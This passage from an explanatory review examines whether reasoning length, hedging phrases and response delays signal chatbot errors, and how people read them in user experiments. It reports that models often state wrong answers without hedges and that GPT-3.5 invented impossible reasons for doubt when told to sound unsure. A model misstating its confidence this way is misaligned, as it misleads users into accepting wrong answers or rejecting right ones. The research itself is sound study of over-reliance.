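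Longer traces have room for more words of doubt, so it is hard to separate the effect of those words from the effect of length. Devic and colleagues think that such words help explain why length predicts errors. They found that errors could also be predicted by counting the points in a trace where the model had several plausible next words, which often came at "maybe" or "wait". Althoubi argues that hedge counts are mostly a measure of length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging expressions scored 0.807 as a predictor of errors, but only 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length. Hedges per token scored 0.611. For this model and task, counting the hedges in a trace therefore adds little to knowing its length.

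### Comparisons with human response times

People also take longer over hard problems, which is one reason a machine's delay might seem familiar. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed data that de Varda and colleagues published in 2025, comparing the time people took on each problem with the number of reasoning tokens that models wrote for it. On 400 visual puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule and draws the resulting grid, the correlation was between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models. Models tended to write more tokens for puzzles that took people longer, but the link was weak.

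The link between people's response times and models' reasoning tokens was stronger in some models on a verbal task. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), 120 people read the beginning and end of short stories and chose the better of two explanations for what had happened in between. Across 160 stories, after adjusting for reading length, the correlation ranged from 0.229 to 0.552 depending on the model, so response times accounted for about 5% to 30% of the variation in reasoning length.

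A single reply is a noisy measure of how hard a question is for a model. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of the model gpt-oss-20b, with more randomness in its word choice, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The figure took 19 runs to settle, but a chatbot user normally sees only one.

The resemblance is weaker when people and models attempt the same problem. On the visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while the models' failed attempts had traces about 26% longer than their successful ones. Many people who failed seem to have given up early, since the fastest quarter of failed attempts involved a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models tended to continue without making progress.

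A long effort was therefore a good sign in a person but a bad one in a model. In the quiz studies, by contrast, people who answered slowly were less sure. Persistence helps people solve puzzles but rarely helps them remember facts.

Each model attempted each puzzle only once, and Wang compared different models on the same puzzle, so the result does not establish that a model's longer attempts are worse than its own shorter ones. The models were also poor at the task. QwQ-32B got 380 of its 400 puzzles wrong, so anyone using it would have had reason to distrust nearly every answer, regardless of how long it took.

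Other tasks gave mixed results. The pattern was similar for questions that call for physical and social intuition, although the difference among people could have been due to chance. On a test of relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. In a joint analysis of the problems they had in common, the models' failed attempts were longer. Each model made only five to eight errors on that test, too few to establish whether its failed attempts tend to be longer or shorter.

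Wang also compared the wording of right and wrong traces, controlling for their length, the model and the problem. On the visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more expressions such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters. On the relational test, wrong traces were more repetitive. Doubtful wording can therefore help identify errors beyond what length shows on one task, while a different sign of error appears on another. This fits Althoubi's finding that doubtful wording added little in mathematics.

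Some differences in how long a model reasons have no clear human counterpart. Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 sentences that people find hard to follow, and simple ones for comparison. It reasoned for longer about the hard sentences, as a person might, but it also got stuck repeating itself on some of the simple ones. It also reasoned for longer about moral and cultural questions in English than in Chinese. Its answers differed between the two languages, so it may have been weighing different considerations, but someone judging by response time could easily conclude that it was less sure in English.

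### What the clock can tell a user

An engineer who knows the model, settings, question type and number of reasoning tokens can compare a trace's length with that of similar traces. With DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, 47% of answers in the longest fifth of traces would be wrong, compared with 20% overall. With Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the figures would be 23% and 19%, so the engineer would do better with another signal.

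An engineer who can also see the model's internal probabilities can choose from several signals of its uncertainty. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tracked how uncertain five small models were about each successive token. Uncertainty fell more steeply in traces that led to right answers. On school mathematics problems, a program trained on these patterns scored up to 0.801 after seeing only the first 300 tokens, so it could flag a likely error before the model had finished. It did much worse on some combinations of model and task, and commercial services often hide these probabilities, as *SELFDOUBT* points out.

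A user who sees only the response time has none of this information. Suppose that half of DeepSeek-R1's slow replies are slow because of its reasoning, and the other half because of a queue that delays right and wrong answers alike. About a third of the slow replies would then be wrong, compared with nearly half if reasoning were the only cause. The user also doesn't know whether the model behaves like DeepSeek-R1 or like Qwen3. The provider may also change the model or its effort setting, and the user would notice only a different typical wait.

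Users can learn a little by comparing response times. If a chatbot takes forty seconds over a hard question and two seconds over an easy one asked straight afterwards with the same settings, a busy server is less likely to explain the first wait. The user then has some reason to think that the model did more reasoning on the hard question, and a weaker reason to check the answer. Users can infer even less from a quick reply, which could result from an easy question, a fast mode, fast hardware or a stored answer.

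## Experiments in which people read hedged answers

Users can recognize doubt more easily from an explicit "I'm not sure" than from a twenty-second wait for a reply. Whether hedges help users depends on which answers include them. Researchers have added hedges at random, matched them to a model's confidence, and added them only to answers they knew were wrong. Comparing the results helps separate the value of the information in a hedge from the general effect of sounding unsure.

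### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they liked. Three groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

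One group saw only answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were right.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
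|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Participants' accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced readers' agreement and confidence and increased their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance.

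The last two rows, which come from an exploratory analysis, show that the improvement came from people agreeing less often with the AI's wrong answers. First-person hedges cut that agreement from 67% to 52%, while agreement with right answers stayed at about 90%. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who got a question wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it.

A random hedge can prompt people to check an answer, though it can't help them pick out the wrong ones. Checking was worthwhile because the AI was right only half the time, while people without it were right 74% of the time. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a similar tendency in a 2025 pilot with only six participants,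 who opened the cited source for 70% of answers with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those without it.

The hedges also seem to have made people more careful in general. Within the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on hedged questions and 73.6% on unhedged ones, and the difference was not significant. Most of the group's advantage over people who saw only plain answers therefore also appeared on questions without a hedge.

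People generally read the hedges as doubt. Of the 186 participants who saw them, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting sources. Ten put the hedges down to the difficulty of the question. A few suspected that the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. Kim and colleagues asked when and why the system "expresses uncertainty", so these replies don't show how many people would have thought of uncertainty unprompted, although "I'm not sure" is hard to interpret any other way.

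Most of these participants misread the hedges, because the placement of the hedges was unrelated to the system's uncertainty. On average, however, the misreading led to better decisions.

That benefit depends on the AI being wrong often. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the gain and the loss balance when

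*p* × 11.7 = (1 − *p*) × 15.2

which gives *p* = 57%. For first-person hedges, the balance point is around 70%. If a chatbot got 90% of such questions right and people reacted in the same way, an impersonal hedge placed at random would lower their accuracy by about nine percentage points. These estimates are rough, and people might react less to hedges from a system they knew to be accurate.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with average ratings of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 for plain answers. Impersonal hedges did not have this effect. A company could therefore lose users by adopting the wording that most reduced over-reliance.

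### Wording matched to the model's confidence

Hedges should be more useful if they appear when the model is unsure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* tested this with 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Each participant saw 40 answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities.

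In the first experiment, participants read the models' usual explanations. On a measure of how well estimates separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored about 0.60. The explanations thus gave readers little of the models' information about which answers were likely to be right. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not clearly better at judging the answers.

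Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models therefore got only 50% to 63% right, and someone used to more accurate answers from a chatbot would have had good reason to expect higher accuracy. The choice of questions can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

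In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three different lengths. Readers' confidence rose with each step, so they understood the order of the phrases. Their confidence also rose with length. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest versions gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. The extra text did not help people separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

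Participants had seen confident and doubtful wording regardless of the model's confidence. To find out what informative wording would do, the researchers kept only the estimates made when the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as when a "not sure" explanation accompanied a low-confidence answer. For all three models, readers' estimates in this subset were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

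This is good evidence that readers can use an informative hedge without training, but nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative. The researchers also used the same data to choose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence, although they report that the exact values made little difference to the results.

A model asked to sound unsure may also invent reasons for doubt. One question described two carts that collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. Its "not sure" version added that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Some readers may have doubted the longer answers because of such arguments rather than the hedge itself.

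Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgements of its answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. On multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answer, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

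A hedge can improve a reader's final answer only if the reader has some way to find a better one. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study improved with uninformative hedges because they could search the web. In the experiment discussed here, participants had little information besides the model's answer, and informative hedges did not help them.

### The two harms of uninformative hedging

When an AI's hedges don't match its errors, users may reject right answers because they are hedged, or accept wrong answers because they are stated plainly. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested false doubt and false confidence separately in a trivia game. An AI called Marvin answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries and got half of them wrong. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they looked up the answer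 instead. They learned the result after each of 50 rounds.

In one version, Marvin sounded sure of every right answer and unsure of every wrong one. Players made the correct choice 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. In the other two versions, the researchers switched the wording on five answers in the first 20 rounds, then made the wording reliable again.

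| Wording in the first 20 rounds | Correct choices early on | Correct choices later |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers sounded sure | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers sounded unsure | 66% | 98% |

False doubt did more damage at first, but players recovered completely once the hedges became reliable. The effect of false confidence lasted longer. Players who had encountered it also relied on hedged answers more often than players in a separate test without feedback (9% compared with 3%), even though every hedged answer in their game was wrong. False confidence may therefore make people pay less attention to genuine warnings.

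Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth to remove people who weren't trying. Players also got immediate feedback, which chatbot users often don't get. The lasting effect of false confidence is plausible but needs a larger test.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared perfectly placed hedges with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty. It used recordings of a puzzle in which a person described pieces and GPT-4.1 tried to place them. The person could not see the model's board, so they might not notice if the model had picked the wrong pink spiral.

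The researchers showed recorded moves to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who rated how likely each move was to be right and how confident the AI sounded. They also said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. Only 36% of the moves were right. Each participant was in one of five groups:

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
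|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

People could not tell right moves from wrong ones with the original messages. Precise descriptions helped, and adding perfectly placed hedges helped further, even though the hedges appeared on only about half of the wrong moves. People made the correct decision, accepting a right move or rejecting a wrong one, about 56% of the time with descriptions alone and 67% with these hedges added.

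The hedges based on the model's uncertainty gave no such benefit, and people made correct decisions about 54% of the time. The researchers had the model estimate the probability that each piece was the intended one, and added a hedge when the estimates were spread widely enough. Of the moves hedged this way, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so the hedge carried very little information.

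Both harms appear when these participants are compared with those who saw the same moves with a description but no hedges:

| Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted with model-based hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Right, not hedged | 69% | 72% |
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |

The largest change was a drop in acceptance of right moves that carried a hedge, but this result is weak because there were only 13 such moves. Acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose by six points. People may have taken the absence of a hedge as reassurance, but the rise could also be chance. The evidence is stronger for the overall comparison, in which people separated right from wrong moves significantly better with perfectly placed hedges than with model-based ones.

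In both groups, hedging lowered people's rating of how confident the AI sounded from about 86 out of 100 to about 35. The groups' decisions therefore differed mainly because the researchers had placed the hedges differently.

Wording that reflected the model's uncertainty more faithfully would not have solved the problem, because that uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. In a separate test, replacing distinct pieces with look-alikes raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the model's stated uncertainty. The model often concentrated its confidence on one wrong piece instead of spreading it over the similar ones.

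First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy in the earlier medical experiment, although Poelitz and colleagues describe it as showing that hedges reduced reliance without improving accuracy. The two experiments are easy to reconcile because participants with medical questions could respond to a random hedge by looking up the answer, while people judging recorded moves could only say what they would do next.

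### Medium doubt and displayed reasoning

The level of uncertainty an AI expresses can affect people even when it is unrelated to the AI's accuracy. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a simulated language model. The model expressed low, medium or high uncertainty in phrases such as "I'm sure that" and "It could be". Medium uncertainty produced the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the model's help was accurate.

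A chatbot that sounded moderately unsure of everything would not show users which answers to check, even though this result seems to favor that tone. The study compared groups of players, so it mainly shows how an overall tone affects people. Medium doubt may have encouraged players to think about a suggestion without dismissing it, though the results do not establish this. Players could also check whether a suggestion fit the clue, while someone who asks about an unfamiliar medical condition usually has no such check. The best tone for a game may therefore not be the best for medical advice.

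Players noticed differences in uncertainty at different levels of accuracy, but the ratings did not fully capture this. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced wording but put accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

A statement of doubt can also influence people when they can read the reasoning behind an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (March 2026), Sun, Wei and colleagues showed 68 people answers to six factual questions, each with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or flawed, and it ended with a statement of certainty, a statement of doubt or neither. Every participant saw all six combinations, so the wording didn't indicate whether the reasoning was sound.

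| | No statement | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.14 | 3.75 |
| Accepted the answer | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.59 | 5.96 | 5.31 |

People again interpreted the wording as expected, but they did not necessarily make better decisions. The researchers varied whether the AI's reasoning was correct, but not whether its answer was. In their example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but in the flawed version its reasoning first places the city in California. If all six answers were correct, every rejection was a mistake, and expressing doubt led people to make more of these mistakes.

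Flawed reasoning lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%. Participants said they used the reasoning to check the AI's logic, and contradictions made them wary. But the statement of doubt, a single closing sentence unrelated to the quality of that logic, lowered acceptance by about as much.

The experiment also varied when the reasoning appeared. One group saw it immediately, another after a short delay that depended on the reasoning's length, and a third only after clicking a button. Acceptance was 89%, 95% and 88%, respectively, and the differences were not significant. With about 23 people per group and nearly everyone accepting the answers, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The delay also applied only to the display of the reasoning and was unrelated to whether the reasoning was correct, so the result is weak evidence about how people respond to waits caused by a hard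 question.

### The same hedge in two languages

The amount of doubt people read into a hedge depends partly on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* reports an experiment with 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person saw the opening words of 60 answers to hard geography questions, half of them in English, and for each one chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

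The Japanese speakers relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than on similarly worded answers in English. Because the same people read both, the difference cannot be explained simply by some individuals being more trusting. The French and German speakers showed no significant difference between languages for weak or moderate wording.

Giving less weight to a Japanese hedge may be sensible, although the researchers treat it as an added risk of over-reliance. When they asked GPT-4o to express its confidence, 59% of its phrases in Japanese were weak, compared with about 4% in English. A hedge that common does little to identify wrong answers. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when its wording was strong, and two Llama models were almost equally accurate with weak and strong phrases.

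Strong wording poses a clearer danger. In Japanese, people relied on 79% of strongly worded answers, and 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. In English, the figures were 66% and 11%. By multiplying these rates, the researchers estimate that someone would accept a wrong answer about 12% of the time in Japanese and 7% in English when GPT-4o uses strong wording. The estimates are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions.

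### Is the weak link the reader or the machine?

Hesitant braking confused some pedestrians about what the car was signalling, but people in these experiments usually understood that a hedge meant doubt. This suggests that the main problem with hedges is how models use them. A rough calculation combining two earlier results can test this.

In Sadi and colleagues' tests, models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people who saw only the opening words of an answer relied on about 90% of plain statements and 10% of hedged ones. The table's first row applies those reliance rates to the models' hedges. The second row replaces those readers with an ideal reader who knows how often hedged and plain answers are right and accepts any answer more likely to be right than wrong. The third row uses the original readers, but with models that hedge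 every wrong answer and no right ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Models' hedges, typical readers | 81% | 70% |
| Models' hedges, ideal readers | 89% | 75% |
| Perfect hedges, typical readers | 90% | 10% |

People would gain little from reading the hedges better, because the hedges contain so little information, but better hedging changes the result completely. No real model could hedge perfectly, and the figures combine different questions and models, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain easily. For hedges as clear as "I'm not sure", the evidence therefore suggests that how the machine uses the cue matters more than how people read it.

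However, the typical readers in this calculation react unusually strongly to hedges. They had seen no answer and could choose to look it up without effort. Kim and colleagues' participants still agreed with about half of the hedged wrong answers. In the puzzle study, people accepted 34% of the wrong moves when hedges were perfectly placed, even though they had noticed the doubt and rated the AI's apparent confidence on those moves at only 36 out of 100. Some over-reliance will therefore remain even with an excellent signal if people don't act on it.

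Readers also make mistakes, such as trusting longer explanations more and taking unhedged statements as certain. The second mistake is serious when most wrong answers carry no hedge, as in Sadi and colleagues' tests.

Most of these experiments also stated doubt clearly and prominently, usually at the start of the answer. Softer wording can be much harder to interpret. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of a statement from 1 to 5 before and after reading a language model's response to it. Some responses disagreed only indirectly, and some mixed disagreement with affirmation. Most forms of disagreement did not reliably lead people to recognise that a statement was false.

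These responses were gentle in correcting the user, but the model may still have been certain that the statement was false. Readers have to decide whether gentle wording expresses doubt, tact or partial agreement, as patients do when a doctor says "possibly". The evidence that people read hedges correctly is therefore strong for an opening such as "I'm not sure, but" and much weaker for a qualification in the middle of a long, friendly reply.

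## Experiments in which people wait for answers

Users may attribute a chatbot's delay to careful thought, a hard question or a bad connection. Researchers have studied these interpretations by setting the delay themselves, so that it carries no information about the answer.

### Waits that pass for thought

Tan and colleagues recruited 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. About half did three creation tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did three advice tasks, such as weighing a promotion against a new job. Each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of an answer, and this delay stayed the same throughout.

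All the answers came from GPT-4o, then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. The software showed only a pulsing cursor until the assigned time was up, then released the model's text at 25 tokens a second. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the answers differed, but random assignment should have made their quality similar on average across conditions. The New York University student newspaper WSN incorrectly reported that the output was identical in all conditions.

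Participants rated the answers from 1 to 7 after finishing all three tasks. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 with a two-second wait, 6.09 with nine seconds and 6.11 with twenty, and both longer waits scored significantly higher than the shortest. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at two seconds to 6.44 at nine, while ratings at twenty seconds did not differ significantly from either. Delay had no significant effect on trust in the information or on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding and how well the answers met expectations.

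The effects were small (a third of a point or less) and appeared in two of seven ratings, so they may be partly due to chance. The researchers excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. A half-second lag would exclude someone in the two-second group but not in the groups with longer waits, so the groups may have differed in more than their waits. Delay did not significantly change how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the chatbot's text.

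Among people who waited two seconds, 27% noticed a delay, compared with 66% at nine seconds and 82% at twenty. When the 140 who noticed one described how it had affected them, about 45% said it made little or no difference, 31% took it for thinking or processing, and 14% suspected a technical problem. One person who had waited twenty seconds each time wrote that it "made me question if my internet cut off". The coders sorted the replies into seven themes, none of which was that the chatbot was unsure of its answer.

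The 43 people (18% of all participants) who inferred deliberation misread the delay, because GPT-4o did no extra thinking in the added seconds. Fewer might have inferred it if the question they answered had not given "thoughtfulness" as an example of a quality the delay might have affected.

### Effort in people and in algorithms

Earlier experiments had found that people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when they came slowly. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In several of them, participants imagined having a job such as sales officer and received forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. They read that each forecast had arrived "immediately", for example, or "after a long pause", but did not actually wait for it.

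In one study, 486 people rated the accuracy of such forecasts on a seven-point scale:

| Source of the forecast | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

To explain the difference, Efendić and colleagues argue that people take slowness as a sign of effort, whether the forecast comes from a person or an algorithm, but give credit for the effort only if the task seems to require it. Of the participants, 81% said that forecasting sales was difficult for a person, while 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. The more effort participants thought a colleague had made, the more accurate they considered the forecast. For the algorithm, perceived effort was unrelated to perceived accuracy.

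This explains why people don't rate an algorithm's slow forecasts higher, but not why they rate them lower. If effort were irrelevant, people would rate fast and slow forecasts the same. The researchers suggest that people may suspect a slow algorithm of having bugs, but they did not test this.

The results for colleagues also seem to conflict with the quiz studies, in which listeners thought that speakers who answered slowly knew less. Efendić and colleagues argue that their participants must have read slowness as effort, since people who read it as doubt would have preferred the fast forecasts. Both readings make sense, because a pause before naming a capital city suggests a struggle to remember it, while one before a sales forecast suggests calculation.

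Two further studies, with 100 people each, varied the difficulty of the task by giving the forecaster either nine or ten useful pieces of information or only one or two. When the task was difficult, participants rated slow forecasts as more accurate than fast ones. When it was easy, they rated slow forecasts as less accurate in one study and about the same in the other. These comparisons combine ratings of colleagues and algorithms, and slowness still improved ratings of colleagues more. The results support the idea that difficulty matters, but they are weaker evidence that slowness makes an algorithm more credible on a hard task.

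Speed also affected choices that involved money. Two hundred people saw twelve football predictions from an algorithm, each with a response time of about 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They picked three and earned five pence for each correct one. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices, and Americans, who knew less about the English league, favoured them more than the British did (67.6% against 59.3%). The researchers had assigned the times at random, so favouring fast predictions cost participants nothing on average.

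### Why the results differ

The two sets of findings are more similar than they look, because people associated slowness with effort in both. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, thoughtfulness, which is close to effort, rose with delay. Trust in the information did not change significantly, and it is closer to the accuracy that Efendić and colleagues asked about. Someone can think that a slow chatbot worked harder without being any surer that it is right. This does not explain the rise in usefulness.

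Expected difficulty could account for it, if people think career advice is harder for a machine than a sales forecast. A master's thesis by Lavnikevich (2026), *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, summarises similar evidence from a 2025 study of ChatGPT's travel recommendations by Kim and colleagues (not the team that ran the medical experiment). People preferred a fast reply when it listed four destinations, but not when it listed thirty. Tan and colleagues found that the effect of delay did not differ significantly between creation and advice tasks, but neither kind of task had a quick, factual answer.

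Most of Efendić and colleagues' participants saw both fast and slow predictions, so they could compare them. Speed made no difference to ratings of the algorithm when the researchers looked only at the first forecast each person saw in those studies. But in another study, 236 people saw twelve predictions that were either all fast or all slow, and the slow ones still got lower ratings. The gap grew from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the last. Tan and colleagues' participants also had one speed each and sent five or six prompts on average, yet they preferred the longer waits. The chance to compare speeds therefore can't explain why the two teams got opposite results.

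Reading about a delay is also different from sitting through one. Some of Efendić and colleagues' descriptions, such as "with a substantial lag", hint at a fault in a way that a pulsing cursor does not. The wording can't be the whole explanation either, because slow predictions did worse even when participants saw only a number of seconds.

On-screen text may also matter. Tan and colleagues deliberately left out labels such as "thinking", which some products display, because they could encourage people to infer deliberation. In *Explaining the Wait*, a study with 194 participants, Zhang and colleagues tested a message that justified a chatbot's speed. The message increased trust and perceived transparency when replies were instant but had no effect when they were delayed. Explaining a delay may therefore do little to change how people see it.

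Users also judge response speed by what they are used to. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) had 202 students ask a chatbot for advice on mobile phone plans. It replied either in less than half a second or after 2.3 seconds on average. The students then rated its "social presence", the sense of being in contact with a person, from 1 to 7.

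| Experience with chatbots | Instant replies | Delayed replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Some | 4.25 | 3.74 |

Delay had significant effects in opposite directions on the two groups, but the average ratings across all the students were almost the same (3.71 and 3.76). Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that newcomers expected the pace of a chat with a person, while experienced users expected an instant reply. They did not measure these expectations. They also did not ask whether the advice seemed correct or what people thought had caused the delay, so the results are better evidence of how natural the chatbot felt than of how people perceive uncertainty.

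Answers in this experiment's delayed condition took 2.3 seconds, about as long as the shortest wait in Tan and colleagues' study. Their participants were all regular users, but of a different kind of machine. A two-second wait may seem slow for a bot that sells phone plans but too quick for a language model giving career advice.

Studies of older chatbots are just as divided. *The Effect of Chatbots Response Latency on Users' Trust* (Choedak, 2020) found that delayed replies increased trust in a chatbot's competence but not emotional trust. According to Lavnikevich, Moon (1999) found that a computer's messages were most persuasive after a delay of five to ten seconds, while Holtgraves and colleagues (2007) found that a bot seemed more reliable when it replied after one second than after ten.

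### The slow chatbot and the hesitant car

In Luo and colleagues' virtual street, more pedestrians attributed the car's jerky braking to uncertainty or hesitation than to a system error. Some of Tan and colleagues' participants suspected a fault, but about twice as many thought the chatbot was deliberating, a much more flattering explanation. The comparison is loose, since one team interviewed people about a car's behaviour and the other asked participants how a delay had affected their opinion of a chatbot.

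The car slowed, sped up and slowed again, so it appeared to reverse a decision. People waiting for a chatbot, by contrast, see no false starts, and the wait usually ends in a fluent answer, so they can easily assume that the time was well spent. A chatbot that wrote half a sentence, deleted it and began again would be a closer equivalent of the car's braking.

Another possible reason follows from Efendić and colleagues' account. Pedestrians may think that stopping for someone in the road should be easy for a self-driving car, and so see hesitation as a sign of trouble. The same people may expect a good answer to a complicated question to take time. No experiment has compared these expectations directly. Pedestrians also have to act while the car is still hesitating, whereas a chatbot user can wait and read the answer.

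Users are sometimes right to take a chatbot's slowness as a good sign. They may learn, for instance, that a service's slower reasoning mode gives better answers. But among replies within one mode, longer reasoning tends to go with more errors, so a user who trusts the slowest replies most may be trusting those most likely to be wrong.

### Whether waiting makes wrong answers more believable

None of the three main sets of experiments shows that people make this mistake. Tan and colleagues used tasks with no single right answer, Gnewuch and colleagues measured social presence and intention to use the chatbot, and Efendić and colleagues mostly had participants rate predictions without knowing whether the predictions were right.

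Lavnikevich tested whether people believed wrong answers. Participants saw 100 questions with prewritten answers and knew that half the answers were false. Simple questions required a fact, such as which planet has the shortest day, and complex ones required an explanation. Each answer arrived after 0.4 or 6 seconds, and participants said whether they believed it. Thirty-six people read the answers in a chat window that showed three moving dots during the wait, and another 34 heard them from a synthetic voice.

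| Answers that people believed | After 0.4 seconds | After 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Text, simple question | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| Text, complex question | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| Voice, simple question | 67.0% | 65.4% |
| Voice, complex question | 71.7% | 68.7% |

The text results fit the idea that people expect hard questions to take longer. The wait lowered belief in simple answers by 2.4 percentage points and raised belief in complex ones by 2.5, but the 4.9-point difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported statistics, is about −2 to +12 points, so there could still be a sizeable effect. With the voice, belief fell for both kinds of question after a long wait.

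Lavnikevich also looked at the middle third of the answers, those neither widely believed nor widely doubted, where people may have had little besides the delay to judge by. In the text experiment, a longer wait lowered belief in these answers from 70% to 61% for simple questions and raised it from 64% to 70% for complex ones. In the voice experiment, only the drop for simple questions reappeared. These comparisons were exploratory and used few questions, so they are better treated as a reason to run a larger study than as evidence of an effect.

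Participants often over-relied on the system regardless of the delay, believing 57% of its false answers in the text experiment and 62% in the voice experiment. In the text experiment, only 28% agreed that the system had seemed to be thinking, and 42% disagreed, so many participants did not take a delay as a sign of thought.

Even if delay truly had no effect on belief, ignoring it could still be a mistake. The delays in Lavnikevich's experiment were unrelated to whether the answers were true, so participants were right to ignore them. But if a model's slow replies are more often wrong, users who ignore the delay miss a warning, even if a weak one. To measure the harm, researchers would have to keep a reasoning model's natural delays and record which wrong answers people accept.

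### The dispute over artificial delay

Some designers slow chatbots down on purpose. Gnewuch and colleagues report that the airline Lufthansa delayed its chatbot Mildred's replies after customers complained that they came unnaturally fast. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might also pace replies deliberately. They cite "positive friction", the idea that a small obstacle can make people think instead of accepting a suggestion automatically. Tan told WSN that it is "not good" when replies come so fast that people don't read them.

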